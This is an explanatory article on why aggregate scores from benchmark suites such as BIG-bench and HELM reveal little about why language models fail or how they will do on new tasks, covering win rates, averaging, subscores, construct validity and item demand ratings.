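# Why broad benchmark suites such as BIG-bench and HELM explain and predict little about language model failures on new tasks

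## How BIG-bench and HELM test a model and report the result

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. The same model may answer exam questions, summarise news articles and write code, so a test of any one skill leaves most of its abilities unexamined. Researchers have responded with ever larger task batteries, which are fixed collections of many tasks that evaluators give to a model and score together. Two well-known batteries date from 2022. Several hundred contributors wrote BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), and the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University developed HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models).

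People mostly use benchmark scores to guess how a model will do at something else, such as powering a product feature or taking a new exam. Critics argue that a benchmark suite shows which tasks a model fails but not why, and that an average over old tasks is a poor guide to a new one. Whether they are right depends partly on how the suites test models and calculate scores.

### One item, from prompt to leaderboard

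Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, illustrate their method with a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The model has to pick the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer). Each question is an item, and the anatomy questions together form a task. HELM calls a task a "scenario" once its subject matter and language are fixed.

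The HELM team puts the item in a longer prompt that starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved examples follow, then the new question, its four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The team turns off randomness in the model's output and limits it to a single token, a word or part of one. The model's answer is correct if that token is D.

A metric is a rule that turns such outputs into a number. The simplest here is exact match, the share of items on which the output equals the correct answer, which is 0.571 in the paper's sample results. Other metrics use the same items. Exact match falls to 0.551 when the researchers disturb the wording, for instance by adding typing errors, and to 0.524 when they change features such as dialect. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, is 0.221, and lower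 is better.

The 0.571 is already an aggregate score, a single number made by averaging results over items, tasks or both. The leaderboard score averages further, first over MMLU subjects and then over MMLU and the other scenarios, so nobody can tell from it whether the model knew the word "homeostasis". Anatomy was not included in the leaderboard score, because the HELM team ran only five of the 57 subjects to save money. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists the five as abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy.

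### BIG-bench

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to BIG-bench, and that human experts attempted the tasks to check the problems and provide a baseline. The subjects range from linguistics and childhood development to physics, social bias and film recommendation. Contributors also tagged their tasks with keywords, such as "common sense" or "logical reasoning", so that readers could look at results by topic.

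BIG-bench normalises scores so that results from such different tasks can be averaged. On each task, 0 represents poor performance and 100 very good performance. The rescaling is linear, so if 0 is set at the 25% expected from guessing among four options and 100 at perfect accuracy, a raw accuracy of 40% becomes a normalised score of 20. Human experts should score close to 100. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 over all tasks.

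BIG-bench's stated aim from the start was to probe language models and extrapolate their future capabilities, which in practice meant running models of several sizes and looking at the trend. The BIG-bench paper notes that this would not work equally well for every task. It rates some tasks high in "linearity", because scores on them rose steadily with model size, and others high in "breakthroughness", because scores stayed low and then jumped.

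Running all 204 BIG-bench tasks takes a lot of computation, and most later users ran fewer. BIG-bench Lite is a small selection meant to reduce that computation. BIG-Bench Hard, the more popular subset, has 23 tasks. As *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes, it excludes every task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. It also excludes any task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. It has up to 250 items per task and 6,511 in all. "Hard" therefore meant hard for the models of 2022. GPT-4 later matched or beat the human raters on 17 of the 23 tasks, and by early 2025 leading models were scoring above 90%.

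Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, attribute this saturation partly to faster progress and partly to the items. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of their items right. Inputs were short, averaging 700 characters. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In one that asked models to recognise shapes from drawing commands, three "L" commands always meant a triangle, so a model could answer correctly without any geometry.

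Their replacement swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one in the same area. They kept revising each task until two reference models from Google both scored below 70% on it, so the difficulty of the new set, like that of the old one, depends on the models available when it was built. They also replaced the ordinary mean with the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if the score on any task is very low. For scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%. On the harmonic mean, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% in early 2025, and the best model specialised for reasoning scored 44.8%.

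### HELM

HELM, from Stanford, classifies the possible uses of a language model by task, type of text and language, and selects 16 core scenarios from them. These cover question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous text classification, all in English. HELM aims to measure seven categories of metric for each core scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. A further 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or the reproduction of copyrighted text.

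HELM's main advance was arguably to test models under the same conditions. Before it, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. The HELM team ran 30 models and raised the average to 96%, using the same prompts for every model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) shows how much prompting matters with Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra with a special prompting method, but the model scored 83.7% with the ordinary five-example prompting used for GPT-4.

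Using the same prompt for every model can still favor some models over others. Liang and colleagues tested models on a set of elementary science questions in two ways. When they compared the probability a model gave to each answer separately, and corrected for how likely the answer was on its own, OPT, an open model from Meta, scored 58.6% and Anthropic's model scored 55.8%. When they showed the models all the options at once, OPT scored 30.9% and Anthropic's model scored 69.6%. They conceded that this raises fundamental questions about what a fair comparison would be.

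They also published every prompt and completion, so other researchers can see which items a model got right and wrong. Much of the later research on explaining and forecasting failures needs these item-level results.

HELM came to rank models by mean win rate. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and these shares are averaged over the scenarios. This makes it possible to combine results even when one scenario uses exact match and another a translation score, but a model's mean win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three models, here called A, B and C.

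| Model | Scores in three scenarios | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | – | 0.17 |

Adding C raises A's score to match B's, even though A and B have not changed any answers, because C loses to A in all three scenarios and to B in only two. A fourth model as weak as C would put A ahead, at 0.78 against 0.67. The ranking changed in this way in HELM's own data, where the top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the table included a smaller Cohere model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such changes to be common, since companies tend to release one model in several sizes with similar strengths.

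Another test varied the choice of scenarios by redrawing HELM's 16 at random a thousand times, with repeats allowed. The top two models swapped ranks in about 22% of draws. Using only a tenth of the items in each scenario left the ranking nearly unchanged. The ranking is therefore sensitive to which tasks are included, and adding more questions of the same kind would do little for HELM's reliability.

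In the post *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) hoped HELM would serve as "a map for the world of language models", but acknowledged gaps that included languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and the way people actually interact with a model. The full HELM paper lists further limits. It was not known how far the models had seen the test items in training, and there was no uniform evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The paper warns that a model with poor results might still suit a particular use, and that a model with good results might not. It also leaves open how to combine the results into one number, while allowing that such numbers are useful in the way that GDP is.

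### Later leaderboards and composite indices

HELM Lite, a successor released in December 2023 that was cheaper to run, still ranked models by mean win rate. Liang and colleagues explained there that averaging different kinds of metrics seemed dubious to them, and that a win rate has meaning only relative to the set of models compared. GPT-4 ranked first overall, but other models beat it at answering questions about stories, answering medical exam questions and translating.

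More leaderboards followed for medicine, finance and other fields. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists newer tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and a tool for reading individual prompts and responses. HELM Arabic, which Stanford CRFM launched in December 2025, reports a mean score across its benchmarks. Active development of HELM has since ended. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

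Combining many tests into one figure has remained common since BIG-bench and HELM were at their most prominent. Composite indices average the results of separate benchmarks, often from different makers. The first Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis was the average of four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and the version that replaced it in 2025 was a weighted average over a larger set. Weighting makes explicit how much a point in mathematics counts relative to a point in programming, a judgement that a plain average leaves implicit, but the combined score still omits the results on individual test items.

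### Explaining a failure and forecasting one

Explaining a failure means naming the property of the item and the property of the model that together produced it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to distinguish two ways of reporting a result. An evaluator can report the share of test mazes that a system solved or the largest maze that it reliably solves. Unlike the success rate, the size limit explains why the system failed on a bigger maze and stays the same if the next test has more big mazes.

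In HELM Lite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4. The evaluators traced this to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well; the scoring was strict, and a correct answer in the wrong format could lose the mark. This explains the lower rank by connecting something the items required (a set format) to a weakness of the model (it strayed from the format). The win rate alone does not explain it, because a model that knew less could have had the same win rate. A BIG-bench keyword such as "logical reasoning" does not explain a failure either, because it applies to a whole task and the model will usually have got some of that task's items right.

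The property that seems to make a task hard sometimes matters little. Kazemi and colleagues tried to make a true-or-false logic task harder by lengthening the expressions, but accuracy stayed high. When they read the answers, they found that the model was rewriting each expression as a line of Python code, which made length almost irrelevant.

Forecasting is a different job. Burden regards it as the real purpose of evaluation and wants evaluators to put predictive validity first, that is, the degree to which a test score forecasts later performance on something else. But "something else" can mean at least four things, and people often confuse them:

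1. A new model's scores on old tasks. Many earlier models have taken the tasks, and the forecaster knows something about the new model, such as its maker and size.
2. A model's average on a task that only other models have taken. The forecaster has this model's scores elsewhere and the other models' scores here.
3. A model's average on a task that no model has taken. There are no scores for the task at all, only its content.
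4. A model's success or failure on one item, such as the homeostasis question.

Even in 2022, HELM's results were mixed on how well a new model's size predicts its accuracy on existing tasks. Larger models were reliably more accurate within one developer's family of models, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families in every scenario.

The second kind of forecast is harder than filling gaps in known results. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained predictors on 56,143 BIG-bench results. When they removed results at random, their best predictor accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the missing scores. This test is easy because the predictor may have seen the same model on the same task with one solved example and with three, and need only fill in the score for two. When they instead removed all the scores of certain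 model families on certain tasks, the figure fell to 86%. That is still high, but the predictor could learn how hard each task was from the remaining families' scores.

Neither percentage applies to a task that no model has attempted. Ye and colleagues thought it would still be difficult to predict sudden jumps in ability from a task's description or text alone.

An aggregate score is almost no help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model scores 0.571 on anatomy, the forecast for every anatomy question is a 57% chance of a correct answer. That forecast will be about right over many similar questions, but it can't identify which ones the model will miss.

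## Why averaging hides causes and limits prediction

The 57% forecast for every anatomy question follows from the way evaluators build an aggregate score, which Burden sets out formally. Take one model and a task with many possible items. Let s(i) be the model's expected result on item i (for right-or-wrong items, its chance of answering correctly), and let p(i) be the probability that item i comes up. The model's expected performance on the task is

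S = Σ p(i) × s(i)

where the sum runs over all possible items. Nobody knows p or s in full, so evaluators give the model N items and take the ordinary mean, in which each item has a weight of 1/N.

Only s depends on the model. The test's designers set the weights through their choice of items, and a different choice gives the same model a different S. *AI Evaluation* (2014) argued that the set of tasks and its distribution together determine what an evaluator measures. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same system would score much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces.

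### Two models that score 80

Suppose a battery has 100 items of three kinds, and two models take it.

| Kind of item | Number of items | Model A, right | Model B, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 57 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Calculation | 20 | 19 (95%) | 4 (20%) |
| Specialist knowledge | 20 | 4 (20%) | 19 (95%) |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

A user wants to run one of them on a new task that involves only calculation. If the rates in the table carry over, A will get 95% right and B 20%. A user who knows only the aggregate score would forecast 80% for both, which is 15 points too low for A and 60 points too high for B.

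The tie between the models also depends on the mix of items. With 20 easy, 20 calculation and 60 specialist items, A would get 19 + 19 + 12 = 50 right, and B would get 19 + 4 + 57 = 80. With 60 calculation and 20 specialist items instead, the two scores would be reversed.

A score of 80 on the original battery puts no limit on a model's calculation rate. A model could score 80 by getting every calculation item wrong and the rest right, or by getting every specialist item wrong and the rest right. The score is more informative about kinds of item that make up a larger share of the battery. To reach 80, for example, a model must get at least 40 of the 60 easy items right. On BIG-bench's 204 tasks, a model that scored 100 on all but one and 0 on the last would still average 99.5. Burnell and colleagues point out that a BIG-bench task on understanding sports counts for as much as one on causal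 reasoning.

Adding up the results also hides the causes of failure. Models A and B each made 20 errors, but 16 of A's were on specialist items and 16 of B's were on calculation. A developer might give A a reference library and B a calculator, but could not choose between these fixes from the two scores of 80.

Real models can differ in this way too. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) sorted 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks by the skills they require. The overall accuracies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were within 0.4% of each other. Yet Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two, on average, at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These are extremes picked from hundreds of skills, so the typical gap is smaller.

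### Items that draw on two skills

Even the full table isn't enough for some forecasts. Suppose the new task asks for drug doses, and each item involves both specialist knowledge and calculation. Model A succeeds on 95% of items that test calculation alone and 20% of those that test knowledge alone. Assume that lapses in one skill are independent of lapses in the other. If an item requires both skills, A should get 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% right. If either skill is enough, perhaps because a model can work out the answer from the numbers given or remember it, A should get 1 − (0.05 × 0.80) = 96% right. The original results don't show which forecast is more likely.

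Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, take these two rules from educational testing, where they are known as the AND gate and the OR gate. The educational versions also allow for slips by test-takers who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe a range of rules between these two, in which strength in one skill partly makes up for weakness in another. The evaluator has to choose a rule based on knowledge of the task.

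The same assumption affects explanations. A single wrong dose could be due to either skill. But under the AND rule, A should fail 81 of every 100 dose items, and in those 81 it will lack the knowledge in 80 and slip in the calculation in only 5, with both happening in 4. Missing knowledge is therefore much more likely to be the cause. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation. In their example, an agent fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It may have failed to grasp that hidden objects still exist, forgotten which wall it was, or been unable to find the way. Its results on other tasks can help rule out some of these causes, but an evaluator who has only the average of all the tasks cannot do this.

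### Performance and capability

Burden calls the usual practice performance-oriented evaluation, which reports results such as the share of mazes solved. Capability-oriented evaluation estimates the underlying properties that make a system do well or badly, for example by reporting the largest maze it can reliably solve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that it can't be observed directly, and "monotonic" means that having more of it does not make success less likely. The evaluator compares the level of the capability with the demands of each item.

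Suppose an evaluator counts the steps in each of the 20 calculation items and finds that model B got all four one- and two-step items right and all 16 longer ones wrong. B's limit is then about two steps. This limit explains the 16 failures. It also implies that B should do well on a new task of two-step sums and badly on one of five-step sums, which an evaluator could not predict from the 20% rate alone.

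Burden and colleagues tried a version of this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for rewards in a simulated arena. They described each of 69 tasks by the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it lay to the left, to the right or behind. They then used each agent's successes and failures to estimate its navigation ability, its visual ability, any bias towards one side, and how erratic it was. They multiplied the two abilities' contributions to success, as in the AND rule, because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward. Agents that were better at one ability tended to be better at the other, but some mid-ranked agents were noticeably stronger in one.

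Burden accepts that capability-oriented evaluation is generally harder, because it requires a detailed understanding of the capability and of how it affects performance. Distance and size are easy to measure in an arena, but it is less clear what makes a legal question or a summary demanding. Performance-oriented scores are still of some use for comparing systems. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but neither may be any good if the items were trivial.

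### What a battery leaves out

If a new task contains the same kinds of item as the benchmark suite but in different proportions, an evaluator with item-level results can recalculate the average using the new proportions. The evaluator can't do this for kinds of item that the suite left out.

There will always be many new tasks, because people can combine existing ones. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. BIG-bench's 204 tasks make 20,706 possible pairs and about 1.4 million sets of three. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) note in *Skill-Mix* that the number of ways to choose k skills from N grows like N to the power k. Items also vary within a task. If ten features matter and each has only three levels, there are 59,049 combinations to test, and each further feature triples the number. Most combinations may never come up in practice, but a general-purpose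 model's users decide which ones do.

HELM is Burden's main case, chosen as one of the better benchmarks of its kind. Its only dataset for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) consists of film reviews from IMDB. Liang and colleagues explain that they had the engineering resources for just one dataset and picked this one because it came with contrast sets, in which small edits to a review reverse the correct answer. Burden calls the result "narrow but very dense". The dataset counts reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those rated 7 or more as positive, so even its coverage of film reviews leaves out lukewarm ones.

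HELM tests summarising on two datasets, both of news articles. They differ usefully in that model summaries reuse much of the article's wording in one and little in the other. Liang and colleagues chose them because researchers had studied them most closely for whether summaries stay true to the source. They acknowledged that the two datasets do not represent the full diversity of summarising, and called for datasets from fields where people have more need of summaries.

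Burden argues that a high score here shows that a model is fairly good at film reviews and news stories. The model might also be good at summarising academic papers, but the score is little evidence of that. The dataset also doesn't vary genre or writing style systematically enough to show which reviews are hard for a model. A program could even score well without analysing sentiment, by recognising the film and looking up its average rating. The contrast sets help expose this shortcut, because an edit that reverses a review's verdict doesn't change the film's rating.

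Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a bigger battery of tests would not solve this problem. They reason that any dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and purposes of its makers, so none can stand for vision or language in general. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper came out a year before HELM and BIG-bench, and its main targets were ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. In ImageNet, for example, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China.

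Raji and colleagues also object to how researchers choose tasks. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and data format. Averaging the results adds a further problem, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be fine for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities through methods such as error analysis and systematically designed test items.

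A poll of a thousand people can represent a country because pollsters know roughly who lives there and can sample accordingly. Benchmark designers can't do the same, because nobody has a list of everything people might ask of a language model. HELM's classification of uses goes some way towards such a list, and at least makes many of the gaps in coverage visible.

Burden agrees with Raji and colleagues that no dataset can include everything, but argues that it doesn't have to. If evaluators can work out which features of an item affect success, and how, they can forecast results on items unlike any in the test. The methods for doing this were barely developed when Burden wrote, and Burden was unsure how to apply them to very general models. Burden puts more blame on leaderboards than on incomplete datasets, because leaderboards encourage developers to pursue a score at the expense of what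 it was meant to represent.

### Subscores

An obvious remedy is to report a score for each category. In the worked example, this would have prevented the worst mistakes, since the calculation subscores are 95% and 20%. There is evidence that it also helps with real models. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights* used skill subscores to send each new item to the model strongest on the skills involved, and accuracy over the 12 benchmarks rose by 3%.

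But a subscore is also an average, so the same formula applies to it. Model B's 20% on calculation reflects how many of the 20 items happened to be short. Burden and colleagues add that conclusions from category scores depend heavily on how evaluators assign items to categories. A dose question could count as medicine or as arithmetic. Category scores are also noisier because they average fewer items. With 20 items, a model whose true success rate is 50% will quite often score 40% or 60% by luck.

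The categories may also fail to match the ways models differ. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many independent signals various benchmarks provide, using a measure that equals 1 when every part of a test ranks models the same way. For the 14 subject scores in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the estimate was 1.1, so they add little to a single average. Using individual items instead gave 6.8, which Sha and Zhao treat as an upper bound. This suggests that the models probably differ in more than one way, but not by school subject.

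### Whether abilities are real

A more philosophical objection to capability-oriented evaluation is that it may reify abstractions. "Calculation ability" is an abstraction, and it may be wrong to treat it as a thing that a model contains in some quantity. Burden and colleagues were wary of this error in 2023, and said one advantage of their method was that it did not turn statistical factors into capabilities.

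Writing alone a year later, Burden defended the practice, using "reify" to mean creating a construct. Science has many useful factors that nobody observes directly, such as gravity. On this view, a construct is justified if people agree on what it means and tests of it have construct validity. Burden warns that a test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for AI. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, is a good indicator of people's ability to deal with new problems. By 1990, heavily hand-coded programs were beating most people on it without having that general ability.

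Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides partly with the critics. On the strictest account of validity, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben finds this account hard to defend for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers to define an ability by its expected relations to other abilities. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the scores don't fit this pattern, either the tests or the theory must change, and it is hard to tell which.

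The explanation for a model's poor results can depend on which skills each task is assumed to require. Jo and Wilson analysed seven small open models' answers to eight sets of questions, four of them from BIG-Bench Hard, using two different sets of assumptions about the skills involved. Under the first, poor results in film recommendation could only mean weak social reasoning. The second also allowed for weak world knowledge, and the same answers then produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

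A good summary of a model's past behaviour may predict its future behaviour even if the summary does not correspond to any real ability, but an explanation requires more. If "weak at calculation" merely restates that B got 16 calculation items wrong, it cannot explain why B got them wrong. It starts to explain B's failures when an evaluator estimates the weakness from one set of items and that estimate accounts for the pattern of failures on another.

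### How often averages mislead

The argument from the formula proves that two models with the same average can perform very differently on a new task, but not that they usually will. If an advantage in calculation always came with a similar advantage in specialist knowledge, models A and B would not exist, and changing the weights would hardly affect the ranking.

The effect of changing the weights on model rankings varies between studies. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, Sha and Zhao found that random weights changed the top model 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models in mathematics, still in the top tenth. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), reweighting the items within a benchmark moved some models by as many as five places. In *BankerToolBench* (2026),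 a test of AI agents on investment banking work, changing the weights of the grading criteria moved no model more than one place.

Scores can change with the cases a benchmark includes, even when the ranking of models stays much the same. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care. Removing one source of cases at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points but left the ranking broadly similar, although one model fell from third to eighth. The average may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing a model, but it is a worse guide to how many urgent cases the chosen model will miss in a clinic.

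An average can also hide how reliable a model is. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave more than twenty models each question in five equivalent wordings. Among pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half swapped rank depending on whether a model had to succeed with at least one of the five wordings or with all of them.

Some researchers accept these limits and defend averages as engineering tools. An average is easy to compute and communicate, and they argue that what it measures doesn't matter much as long as it rises and falls with how well models perform in use. Jo and Wilson do not object to this use of benchmarks, but they worry about people who reuse the scores for other purposes without revisiting the assumptions behind them.

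## What benchmark questions demand of a model

A developer can use an average benchmark score as an engineering tool without knowing what it measures. But someone who takes a low score on a "reasoning" test as a sign of weak reasoning assumes that the questions require reasoning and little else. That assumption concerns the test's construct validity, much of which researchers can investigate by examining the questions before any model answers them.

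Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides it into several parts. A written test of whether a model can work out drug doses has face validity if it looks like a sensible test of dosing, and content validity if it covers every important aspect of the job, which a test with only adult patients would not. It has ecological validity if it resembles real settings, where the patient's weight may be somewhere in four pages of notes. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast how many dosing errors the model makes on a ward. Convergent validity requires scores to rise and fall with those on other dosing tests, and discriminant validity requires them to be only weakly related to scores on tests of other abilities.

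The questions alone can reveal a lot about face and content validity and something about ecological validity. The other parts require scores.

### How designers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark designers deal with these issues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what support they offered for their claims.

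| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Took items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

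Even a definition often doesn't make clear what a benchmark measures. Nearly half of the definitions were of ideas that researchers understand differently, such as "harmlessness". And 61.2% of the benchmarks tested something with several components, such as the ability to act as an agent, which includes recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right format.

The choice of questions may matter most for forecasting. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A benchmark of AIME problems would therefore not predict how a model performs with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

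The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should also acknowledge the weaknesses of any data they reuse, check whether models have seen the items in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability. Some of this is easy to do. For instance, if a test requires a strict answer format, the designers can test formatting separately or let the model try again. Doing this in HELM Lite would have helped to show how much of GPT-4 Turbo's lower rank came from its trouble following instructions.

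As a worked example, Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Its designers attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They knew arithmetic mistakes could also affect the results, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead let every model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would evaluate. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, although models have done much worse on new, similar questions, probably because their training data included the originals. They want more clarity from people who treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

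The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it leaves out BIG-bench and HELM, both published in a journal. A more basic limit is that the review mostly records good and bad practice. A benchmark might follow all eight recommendations and forecast poorly, or forecast well even though its designers never discuss validity.

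### Rating a question on 18 scales

One suggestion for GSM8K was to rate how much of each skill every problem requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had already done this for otherebenchmarks in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items on 18 scales. The items came from 20 benchmarks and covered subjects from chemistry to law school entrance exams.

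Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people think. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences (the last including mathematics). The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. "Atypicality" is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a familiar one. "Volume" is how much work the item contains. For example, an item with ten simple sums is harder than an item with one if all ten answers must be right, even though each sum requires the same skill at arithmetic. Each item also has a value for how hard its answer is to guess.

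A demand level is a question's rating on one of the 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5+ for very high demand. To make a 4 on one scale comparable to a 4 on another, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb based on how many people could answer. Almost everyone should manage level 1, about one person in ten level 2, one in a hundred level 3 and one in a thousand level 4. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

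Zhou and colleagues did not check these proportions by testing people, and one of their examples fits them badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds get it right.

The rating itself is simple. In one item, a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long is enlarged in proportion until it is 10 cm wide, and the model has to pick its new length from ten options. (The answer is 15 cm.)

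1. GPT-4o receives the rubric for one scale, in this case knowledge of the formal sciences. The rubric describes all six levels and gives three sample questions for each.
2. GPT-4o then reads the item, reasons in writing about how much of this knowledge it requires, and finishes with a whole number. It chose 2, which is about middle-school level. Human raters also settled on 2.
3. GPT-4o repeats the process with the other 17 rubrics. None of those ratings was higher than 2.

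The result is a list of 18 numbers that describe the item and do not depend on how any model answers it. Covering every item took 289,944 ratings, far more than people could easily have provided, because the human raters needed 30 minutes to an hour to rate 50 items on a single scale.

Five people, all of them authors of the paper, checked a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed, and a majority vote settled smaller differences. The paper measures agreement with an index that compares how far ratings differ with how far random ratings would:

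r = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

The index is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters before they talked, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report 0.83 with DeepSeek-V3, an open model, in place of GPT-4o. When they shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice items, the index between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92.

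This is fairly good evidence that the ratings are repeatable, though doing better than random is a low bar. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because the human raters had worked on the project themselves. GPT-4o's large errors were also all overestimates, since Zhou and colleagues found no items that it rated two or more levels below the human raters. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it 0, perhaps because they saw it as natural science. Such errors could make a benchmark seem to require more unrelated abilities than it does.

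### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhou and colleagues used these ratings to check whether each benchmark measures what its designers intended. They translated each benchmark's stated aims into their 18 scales, then applied two criteria.

- **Sensitivity:** on a scale that the benchmark is supposed to measure, the items' demand levels should have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1.
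- **Specificity:** on every other scale, the mean should be below 2.

A benchmark with half its items at level 1 and half at level 3 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it just passes the test of sensitivity. A benchmark with every item at level 4 has a standard deviation of 0 and fails the test, even though it clearly requires the ability. It can show whether a model can handle level 4, but not whether a model that fails has its limit at level 1 or level 3.

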